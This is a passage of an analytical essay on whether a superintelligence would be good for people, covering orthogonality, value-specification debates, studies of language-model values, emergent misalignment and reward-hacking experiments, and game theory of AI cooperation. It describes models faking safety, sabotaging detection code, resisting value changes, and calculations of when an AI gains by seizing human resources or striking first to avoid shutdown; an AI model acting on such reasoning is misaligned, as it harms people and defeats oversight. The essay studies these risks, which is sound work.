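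J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who wrote *Beyond AI*, is more hopeful. He argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, and expects machines to reach a "hyperhuman morality". Human brains have hardly changed over recorded history, so better brains can't explain the improvement. Knowledge, argument, wealth and laws might, and a superintelligence would have plenty of the first two. But any effect they had was on people who already felt some sympathy for one another. Persuading people to extend their sympathy from the tribe to strangers is different from creating sympathy where there is none.

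The AI researcher Mark Waser holds a similar view. According to Armstrong, Waser thinks that any AI that starts with some mild constraints will be drawn to certain moral systems. If Waser is right, builders have an easier job because they need only get the starting point roughly right, but they still can't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI moral.

### Good, but not necessarily good for people

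The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a complete superintelligence would be benevolent because it would understand what every creature's experience feels like. He argues that anyone who fully grasped another's agony would want to end it as if it were their own, so a callous machine would be ignorant of something important. That may be true, but a machine might not need this knowledge to displace people, just as people don't need to know what a chicken feels to run a slaughterhouse.

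Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, doesn't expect a full-spectrum superintelligence to give humans special treatment. He writes that it would have no more reason to be human-friendly than to be "Aryan-friendly", and he finds it unclear how such a mind could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as they do now. It might only stop people from eating meat, or it might redesign them. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that values people only because it values all conscious or intelligent life, and calls people's chances of survival "at best unclear".

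Dung accepts that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Even someone who agrees should want to be very sure that extinction would be good, and people would struggle to check. A machine that had made a moral mistake could offer them arguments as impressive as those of a machine that had discovered a surprising moral truth.

### From possible goals to likely ones

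The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't cover how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A malevolent superintelligence is possible in the same sense as one whose goal is to build benches, but few people would want a malevolent one. It is also unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that hates people has to care about what happens to them, and that takes a goal nearly as exact as loving them would.

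An accident is more likely to produce an indifferent machine than a malicious one. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the issue as "not malice, but indifference". Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He wouldn't expect people to survive in the long run, because the system would have no reason to leave them anything it could use for science.

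The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because humans aren't automatically nice either. He is right that the lack of a guarantee doesn't make disaster likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but expects certain kinds of mind to tend towards certain kinds of goal in practice.

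Pessimists argue that human extinction is likely, not just possible, because hardly any of the countless goals a machine could have involve people. In his talk, Joshua Fox added that humans could survive in only a very narrow set of the possible arrangements of atoms. On this reasoning, a machine powerful enough to arrange matter as it likes would almost certainly choose an arrangement without us.

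The problem with counting possible goals is that for every goal such as "make as many benches as possible", there is another that adds "but leave the Earth to people". If we pair the goals this way, half of them leave room for us. Pessimists can answer that the longer goal is more complicated and so less likely. That may be true, but it is a claim about how machines acquire goals, and the number of possible goals doesn't support it.

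Many goals also don't require rearranging all matter. A machine that only wants to win today's chess game, for example, has little use for most of the matter on Earth. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep their options open. He didn't find a general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that his results only weakly supported Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

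The most important reply is that developers don't choose goals at random. Armstrong, though he defends orthogonality, expects builders to aim for a narrow range of goals. How much this helps depends on how close training gets to those goals before anyone tests the result. Suppose that safe machines always pass a safety test and unsafe ones pass 1% of the time by pretending to be safe. If only one goal in a billion is safe and training picks at random, a machine that passes has only about one chance in ten million of being safe. If training instead produces a safe machine one time in ten, passing the same test raises the chance to about 92%.

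Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces strange drives that happen to earn rewards during training but will lead to different behavior once the machine is more powerful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry seriously in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, but finds it less alarming than they do, especially for machines of intermediate ability. His main reason is that people need machines that refuse to go rogue, which a machine with some odd drives might still do. They don't have to build machines whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the limit.

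### What language models value as they grow

Researchers can now ask models of different sizes what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these two at a time to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which it would prefer. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

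They then fitted a score to each outcome. If outcome x has an average score μ(x) with variance σ²(x), the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

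Larger models had more coherent preferences. Incoherent preferences can form a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's.

None of this shows that the preferences are good, since a perfect bench-builder would have no cycles in its preferences either. Mazeika and colleagues found some preferences that they call shocking, including cases where models valued themselves above humans. According to the summary of their results in *Institutional AI* (2026), models also valued human lives differently by region, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. The last result fits Bostrom's prediction about goals better than it fits the hope that intelligence brings goodness.

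The method is limited because each answer was a single letter about an imaginary situation, which may tell us little about what a model would do in a real one. A forced choice can also make a slight but consistent preference look like a strong one. If a model values two lives equally but nearly always picks the same one when forced to choose, the fitted scores will suggest that it values that life far more.

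Two studies compared larger models with people and got opposite results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Bigger models agreed more with human choices, but having ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) reduced the distance from human preferences by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would require a model roughly a thousand times larger.

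Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year, and asked them to rate how wrong each behaviour was from 0 to 4. On average, the models rated harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more wrong than a representative sample of Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less wrong. At almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

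Different questions and different groups of people might explain the disagreement. In any case, distance from average opinion doesn't measure goodness. In the original driverless-car survey, people tended to spare executives over homeless people, so a model that agreed with them more closely wouldn't obviously be better. A liberal might see moral progress in Kirgis's larger models, while a conservative might see growing bias. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because he had few questions and one human sample. He also notes that Nunes and colleagues found that models' answers to this questionnaire were inconsistent with their answers to another based on the same theory.

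He couldn't tell which part of training caused the differences either, but models from the same company tended to resemble each other. We would expect this if companies had shaped their models' values through fine-tuning, in which they reward the answers they want. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that retraining a model to reflect the views of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, even in new scenarios.

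Even if every large model gave admirable answers, that would be weak evidence for moral convergence, because developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of moral argument. A better model will reproduce those arguments better whether or not moral truths exist. Models from different companies may agree because they were trained on much the same text. A large model can also describe exactly what honesty requires without being more honest. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, was both more capable and more deceptive than its predecessor.

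A better test would use models whose training data didn't already contain modern moral views. Researchers could train models of several sizes only on texts written before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright. If the larger models, unprompted, condemned it more firmly than the texts did, that would be some evidence that intelligence can find moral truths that the writers missed. If the larger models were only better at defending slavery, that would count in favour of Hume's view.

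## Whether the makers could give it the right values

If intelligence alone doesn't make a machine good, its makers have to give it good values. They must decide what those values should be, and then give the machine exactly those, rather than values that only looked the same while they were building it. A long early argument over how to do this began in 2001 with a column in a computer graphics magazine.

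### Hibbard's loving machine

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, didn't believe in controlling machines with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and that he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". But anything that learns needs values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest, and in people emotions do this job. He wanted the machine's basic emotion to be unconditional love for all humans, and proposed three steps:

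1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build what they have learned permanently into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewards these machines and unhappiness punishes them.
3. Have the complex machines learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use the predictions as rewards too.

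Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred a machine modelled on a mother, who values each of her children and attends to whichever one needs her. He also thought the machine should not value its own interests, because people could never resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

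### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought the plan would be fatal. He said in a 2003 message, quoted in Hibbard's reply (Hibbard, 2003), that a drug that made everyone euphoric or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. By 2006 he had changed the example from mannequins to molecular smiley faces that filled the galaxy. The machine would seem to work well at first, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people.

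In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's story required a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He expected a superintelligence to recognise human expressions better than any person can.

In an email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that the machine could tell them apart, but answered that noticing a difference between two things isn't the same as putting them in different classes. Anybody can tell the Mona Lisa from a living woman, but many people would say that both are smiling. Whether the machine counts a smiley face as happiness depends on the rule it has learned, and the makers' examples may fit several rules.

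*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) illustrates this with a story that may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A far larger network could have made the same mistake, because sorting by weather and sorting by tanks both fit every example. Sorting by weather was wrong only because the army wanted to find tanks.

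Many rules can fit the same labeled examples. Suppose pictures have only three pixels, each black or white. There are 8 possible pictures and 2^8 = 256 rules for sorting them into "happy" and "not happy". If the trainers label five pictures, 2^3 = 8 of those rules agree with every label, and they split evenly on each of the three remaining pictures. With pictures 256 pixels on a side, there are 2^65,536 pictures and 2 to the power of that number of rules, so no one could label enough pictures to leave just one rule. Every learner must therefore favor some rules over others from the start, and the makers need it to favor the same ones they do.

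As with possible goals, the number of possible rules alone doesn't show that a machine will learn a bad one. Modern networks usually sort new photographs much as people do. The worry is about cases unlike any of the training examples, and a superintelligence could create such cases itself.

Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this changed nothing important, because the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake, which was that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face objection but called that argument moot. The new problem resembled the euphoria drug, the less noticed half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection. Better recognition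 of happiness can't solve it, because the altered people really would be satisfied.

### Understanding people without caring what they mean

Hibbard's super-intelligent lawyer illustrates the distinction he and Yudkowsky were arguing about. A lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows exactly what the legislators intended, and this knowledge helps her find the loophole. Similarly, a machine might know that its makers wanted real happiness and still make smiley faces, because its values reward making them.

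Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, thought such a machine was impossible. His example was a machine that tries to make people happy and decides to put them all on a dopamine drip against their will. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its knowledge is incomplete and it has to cut its searches short.
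2. When it announces the drip, its programmers tell it that a design error has led it to a plan they never intended.
3. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusion as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. An intelligent system wouldn't tolerate this contradiction, and would probably redesign itself to remove it.

The weak point is the third step, which treats a goal as if it were a belief. An intelligent machine will correct a belief when it finds that it's false, but a goal doesn't describe anything that it could get wrong. If the machine's goal is to maximise a certain signal in human brains, it may be right that the drip will do that. When the programmers protest that they wanted something else, which the machine probably knew already, it has no reason to stop unless its goal gives weight to what they wanted. People treat their own desires in much the same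 way. Someone who learns that humans evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive doesn't conclude that eating chocolate is a logical error.

The makers could instead build a machine whose goal is to do what they mean. But they would have to give it this goal before it became superintelligent, when it might misunderstand what they mean. A superintelligence could tell them how to write the instruction properly, but by then it would already have its goals.

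Loosemore was more convincing about design. He complained that the frightening stories all assume a machine that pursues one explicit goal by logic. He expected successful machines to be more like human minds, in which many weak constraints limit one another and no single badly worded goal can dominate. Language models have turned out closer to his picture than to the logical machine. Yudkowsky had discussed a safeguard in which the machine checks its plans with the programmers, but he feared that it would rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore reasonably asked why it would do that before checking whether they wanted their brains rewired. The machine wouldn't if it had to ask before acting, but it might if it only had to end up with their approval. So the safeguard can work, but it depends heavily on its wording, which was Yudkowsky's point.

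### Simple rules and great power

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, asked what would happen if the makers gave the machine an established moral theory. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that gives its owner fifty years to choose a consistent set of moral principles, then enforces them exactly as stated, throughout the universe and for ever. The table lists some of the principles they considered and the results they feared.

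| Principle | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | The machine fills space with tiny digital minds that repeat one very pleasant experience |
| Maximise pleasure in human brains | It alters people so that lying still on the ground feels wonderful |
| Minimise human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people to want only things that are easy to provide and don't conflict |
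| Never harm a human | It has no permitted action when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

A person who sincerely believes that suffering is the only evil doesn't try to end it by wiping out humanity, partly because he couldn't and partly because he cares about other things too. A powerful machine with only that principle would be able to, and it would have no other values to stop it.

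The makers can't solve this by writing down everything they care about, because people don't know their own values well enough. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two women's photographs. The researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and some gave reasons such as "I like her smile" when they had chosen a woman with a solemn expression.

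The genie is an extreme case, since it has unlimited power, follows its instructions literally and never lets anyone change them. If a machine gained power gradually and accepted correction, people could notice a bad principle while they were still able to replace it. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they haven't shown that every moral theory would fail. But they make a strong case against giving a very powerful machine one simple goal and no way to revise it.

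### Ways to avoid writing the values down

Most serious proposals therefore leave the machine to work out part of the answer. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) suggested that it treat its goals as a best guess at what its programmers were trying to give it, and treat what they say as evidence. It would then regard a mistake in its goals as something to fix, rather like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game. But the programmers still have to define what the machine is guessing at. If they define it as whatever they would say they wanted, the machine can succeed by changing what they say. By 2006 Yudkowsky couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in the paper that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard probability theory.

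His next proposal, in 2004, was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which he summed up as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a machine following this plan would give more weight to the wish, provided she would still hold it after learning more and thinking longer. The machine would do this for everyone and act only where the improved wishes agreed. This leaves room for moral progress, whereas a machine built in 1800 to serve people's existing wishes might have protected slavery indefinitely.

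The main difficulty is that people's improved wishes might have little in common. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing doubts that hermits and Wall Street traders, or neo-Nazis and their opponents, would converge on politics or morality even after long reflection. If the machine acts only on wishes that nearly everyone shares, it will do little beyond meeting basic needs, but if a majority is enough, it may impose that majority's values on everyone else. Prinzing admits that the hermit and the trader might at least agree to live apart, but nobody can check any of these predictions because nobody has ever observed an extrapolated volition.

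In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wanted principles that could apply to a universe that humans no longer ran. He began with happiness but worried that a machine might turn the universe into one endless orgasm, with no minds or lives left in it. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. Happiness and growth still wouldn't protect humans, who, he wrote, "are basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice, and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

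Choice gives people only limited protection, because Goertzel doesn't make it absolute. When two beings want incompatible things, he sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth overall. Suppose a town wants to keep its valley and a superintelligence wants to cover the valley with computers. The computers would probably produce more complex patterns than the town, and perhaps more happiness too, so Goertzel's rule would favor the superintelligence, as it would in almost every later dispute. Goertzel called his preference for this future tentative and wanted much more research with primitive AI systems first.

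Prinzing himself proposes telling the machine to love humanity and letting its understanding of love deepen as it becomes more intelligent. He means the kind of love between close friends and family members, together with compassion, and he wants the machine to love everyone equally. Psychologists have found that people in different cultures largely agree that such love involves trust, care, honesty, friendship and respect. Loving relationships also exist, unlike extrapolated volitions, so a machine could study them. Prinzing adds that love isn't a matter of maximising anything, so someone who killed a healthy man to give his organs to five patients couldn't claim to have loved him.

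This is the most appealing of the proposals, and it returns to the spirit of Hibbard's. But Prinzing explicitly assumes that engineers have already solved the problem Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about, which is how to give a machine the concepts its goals refer to. If the machine's concept of love is slightly wrong, it will study the wrong relationships and get better at the wrong thing.

### What language models changed

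Prinzing's assumption is much easier to accept now that a language model can explain why a dopamine drip isn't what people mean by happiness, and why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. The model learned this from enormous amounts of human writing, without anyone having to define happiness. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, asked whether Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, should therefore conclude that giving AI good values is easier than it had thought.

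People often take Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, to say that MIRI expected machines not to understand human values. He expressly denies this. His argument separates three achievements:

- The machine understands what people value.
- People can get from the machine a usable judgement of how good any outcome is.
- The machine acts on that judgement.

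Barnett points out that the second requires more than the first, because a machine that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He thinks the early writers treated this second problem as a major unsolved one, mainly because human values are so complex. He also thinks GPT-4 came close to solving it, since anyone could ask it which outcomes were good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

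Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care. The record supports their account of what they expected a superintelligence to know, since Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that it could tell smiley faces from smiles. But the record also supports Barnett, because *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as "one of communication" and says that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". Language models have learned those boundaries imperfectly, but far better than that passage suggests they would. They also learned them while still too weak to be dangerous, so makers no longer have to wait for a superintelligence to explain human values.

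A better reply is that judgement as good as an ordinary person's may not be enough for a very powerful machine, because a machine that considers far more plans is more likely to find the ones it misjudges. Suppose a model judges plans well, but one plan in a million is a disaster that it rates as wonderful. Someone who uses it to compare ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of meeting such a plan. A machine that uses the same model to search ten million plans for the highest rating is almost certain to find several, and it will choose one of them.

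Makers can reduce this risk by limiting how hard the machine searches for plans. They could have it consider only kinds of plans that people have tried before, or have several different judges rate each plan. They would give up some benefits that a competitor might not. Still, these are ordinary engineering choices, and when Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing, nobody had a judge good enough to be worth protecting this way.

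### Whether trained values hold in new situations

Barnett's third achievement, getting the machine to act on good judgements, depends on training. Developers reward a model for behaving well in the situations they think of and hope that it will behave well in others. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training can affect behaviour in those other situations unpredictably. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to coding. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

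The researchers also ran a version in which users asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the retrained model didn't become malicious. The original training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the broad one. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine might learn a different rule from the one its trainers had in mind, but the rule in this case was about character, which people would recognise, rather than an accidental feature like the weather.

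This is partly good news for makers, because good behaviour may spread as widely as bad. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model damaged in this way. They also found that a pattern of activity inside the model, associated with disreputable characters, increased when the model went wrong.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested a more realistic case. Its researchers gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks in which the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They then gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like questions and, as in the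 tank story, the results looked good where the test resembled the training. The model behaved well in chats but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

The researchers' most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Presumably cheating with permission no longer implied anything about what sort of assistant it was. It is encouraging that a single line of instructions can have such an effect, but few people would have predicted it, and makers who have to discover such things by experiment need time to do so.

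The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's planted-target test but not on the British institute's test with simulated suppliers, though the institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

In the retraining experiments, researchers found the faults because they could still tell good behaviour from bad, and the repairs took little effort once the faults were known. In an intelligence explosion, machines would increasingly face situations that no tester had thought of, and people would find it harder to judge the machines' behaviour in them. Machines would also do more of the training. A model with a slightly wrong standard of honesty might then grade its successor's answers by the same standard and approve them.

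## Whether a superintelligence would gain by cooperating with people

Suppose the makers fail, and the machine pursues only its own goal. It might still treat people well if that helped it reach the goal. Fox and Shulman doubted that this would last once people could no longer reward or punish the machine. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us work out when they would be right.

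### Why repetition helps

The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, uses a commercial version in which a buyer and a seller have no court to enforce their bargain. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

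Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A party that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner, and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. Two rational strangers who meet once will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been honest.

If two parties expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats once. The threat works only if they care enough about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the party is impatient or thinks there may be no next round.

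- Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Cheating now brings 5, then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. When δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25.

The game must also have no known last round. If both parties know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Then they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

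A superintelligence would probably be patient enough to cooperate, since it needn't grow old and will give the future a lot of weight if its goal takes centuries. But people's threat to stop cooperating works only if the machine would do worse without them and they are still there to carry out the threat.

### When one side is much stronger

Now suppose the machine is strong enough to take what people have. Trading with them brings it 3 a year. Seizing their resources brings 10 at once and then *a* in every later year, where *a* is what the machine can make from those resources without human help. Let δ be 0.9.

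- Trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
- Seizure is worth 10 + 0.9a/(1 − 0.9) = 10 + 9a.

A machine does better by trading than by seizing only while a is below 20/9, or about 2.2. Its a might be 1 if it needs people to run its power stations, which favors trading, but 5 if it has its own robots, which favors seizing.

This assumes the seizure is certain to succeed. If it might fail, and people would then switch the machine off for good, the machine has to multiply the value of a successful seizure by the chance that it succeeds.

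| What the machine makes alone each year (a) | Value of a successful seizure | Trade is better if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | trade is always better |
| 2 | 28 | trade is always better |
| 3 | 37 | 81% |
| 5 | 55 | 55% |
| 10 | 100 | 30% |
| 20 | 190 | 16% |

So a superintelligence may leave people alone because it needs them or because attacking them is too risky, and a strong reason of one kind can make up for a weak one of the other. Even a machine that could crush people may spare them if it needs them, just as a beekeeper who could easily destroy his hives keeps them for the honey. *Benevolence*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki (JoshuaFox, 2012), is therefore too strict in saying that kindness serves a machine's interest only while people have roughly equal power.

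The beekeeper also takes most of the honey. Similarly, a machine that needs human work could force people to do it instead of paying them, so people might survive because they are useful but lose their freedom. The calculation doesn't include forced work as an option.

Patience made cooperation easy among equals, but it helps much less here. The machine does better by trading only if a is below 10 − 7/δ. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves this limit from 2.2 to 2.9, and no amount of patience raises it above 3. Once the machine can make more each year by itself than by trading, it gains more by seizing, however patient it is.

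An intelligence explosion would change all these numbers, mostly to people's disadvantage. Suppose a is 1 today and will be 4 in ten years. Seizing now is worth 19, so the machine trades. In ten years, seizing will be worth 46 and trade 30. A machine that foresees this will trade reliably for ten years and then stop trading.

People could try to keep machines dependent on them by not letting machines run everything a machine needs. They could also reduce what a machine would gain by seizing control. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would destroy resources the machine wants if it took over, like the Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders were dead. It might deter a machine that couldn't find or disable it. But people need many of the same resources, which a false alarm would also destroy.

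### What a weaker partner can still sell

Economists use the principle of comparative advantage to answer the worry that machines will stop needing people. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up the least to produce.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

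The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep their jobs beside superhuman AI for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine a machine whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any person could, but chip time used to steer repair robots can't be used to find primes. It might therefore hire people to maintain the computers and give them something it can easily produce in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. There will always be more primes to find, however clever the machine becomes, so this arrangement could last for a very long time.

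They add the condition that the machine must be short of something people don't use much of, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, hiring people makes no sense, because people need energy to stay alive and the machine would get more work from the same energy by using it directly. In that case, they write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

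The shortage seems unlikely to stay limited to chips. Making chips takes energy, minerals, water and factory time. A machine short of chips will build more chip factories until something else runs short, and sooner or later that will include things people use. Salib and Goldstein's condition could hold for years while factories are slow to build, but a superintelligence would be working hard to end it.

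A more basic problem is that comparative advantage guarantees that a person has something to sell, but not that the price will be enough to live on. Suppose a robot could do a person's job for $20,000 a year, so machines would never pay him more than that. Suppose also that the land, water and energy that keep him alive would earn $50,000 a year if they were used for computers instead. If he has to rent these things in an open market, the machines will outbid him and he will starve, even though he still has a comparative advantage in something.

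Hanson remarks in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that most horses could not earn subsistence wages after people found better ways to do their work. A horse must still have had a comparative advantage over a lorry at some task, but that work was worth less than the hay the horse ate.

If the person in the example owns the land, he is much better off, since he can live on it or rent it out for $50,000 a year. But a machine that can take the land gains $50,000 a year and loses only what it saved by hiring him, which is less than $20,000. The theory shows that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by stealing. The person's title to the land protects him only if somebody enforces it.

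### Law in place of shared values

Hanson thinks that people should rely on this kind of protection. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he says he asked his students what robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Experts at a workshop he attended were happy with powerful robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important.

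Hanson thinks the experts missed the main point, and asks his readers to imagine moving to another country. They would want to earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or belongings. They wouldn't look for a country full of sickly and stupid people, or choose one by studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. When machines become vastly more capable than people, the closer comparison is choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they depend on their neighbours respecting their property. Hanson thinks that if machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, whatever the machines value.

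This would solve the problem of the man whose work can't pay for his food, as long as he has savings, but it doesn't explain why the machines would keep respecting his property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post written in response to Hanson, gives the most careful answer. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group attacks. A machine that wants to rob people must persuade those who hold most of the power to change sides at the same time, and anyone it approaches may report it. Those who join might also become the next victims, since the first successful robbery makes another easier to organise. Both risks could deter even machines that have no sympathy.

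The arguments for cooperation are strongest when people own little. Suppose people hold 0.1% of the world's wealth and the machines would lose half of all wealth if property rights broke down generally. The machines would then expect to lose by robbing people if doing so raised the chance of a breakdown by more than 0.2 percentage points. But at the start of an intelligence explosion, people own nearly everything and the machines own nothing, so the machines have the most to gain from robbery and the least to lose from a breakdown. People would have to get through that period before they could have the comfortable retirement Hanson describes.

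The post also describes where the protection fails. A machine more powerful than everyone else combined doesn't need to persuade anyone to join it. Three machines that together are more powerful than the rest would find it much easier to conspire than millions would. A sharp line between the strong and the weak is also dangerous, because each of the strong can guess that the others will side with the strong, and robbing the weak sets no obvious precedent for robbing anyone else. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, all under the same laws.

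History supports the worry about a sharp line between groups. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokee and against the state of Georgia, but within a few years the government had driven the Cherokee off their land. American settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be next. A legal system can protect one group's property very well while another group loses everything, and the line between humans and computers is extremely clear.

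The machines might be able to take human property legally. If they control the government, they can tax it or buy it compulsorily at a price they set. Retired people have some defence against this, because they vote and because most younger voters expect to be old one day. Humans would not have that second defence against machines, which don't expect to become human.

One reader of Hanson's essay asked why, if people can build machines to value obeying the law, they shouldn't give them other good values as well. This objection partly misses the point, since Hanson relies on machines enforcing the law on one another, and a machine that fears punishment can obey the law without valuing it. But in a world run by machines, the law will be enforced only if the machines want it enforced. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another LessWrong post, objects that even successful trade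 is a poor second best. A person benefits from trading with the world economy, but she would benefit far more if the economy's main goal were to please her.

That is true, but people may not be able to get the better outcome. Chalmers's ideal is to prove that machines and all their successors will keep benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says he thinks it would be far easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, under contracts that courts enforce. He is right that people have long experience with contracts and none with provably good machines, but all their experience with contracts comes from dealings among people, none of whom was much more intelligent than all the others.

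### Giving machines something to lose

Hanson's plan requires machines to own property, which they can't do at present because an AI system is itself the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein think this makes conflict more likely. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and a legal right to do so. A capable machine that expects this has good reason to attack first, and people who foresee that have reason to attack even earlier.

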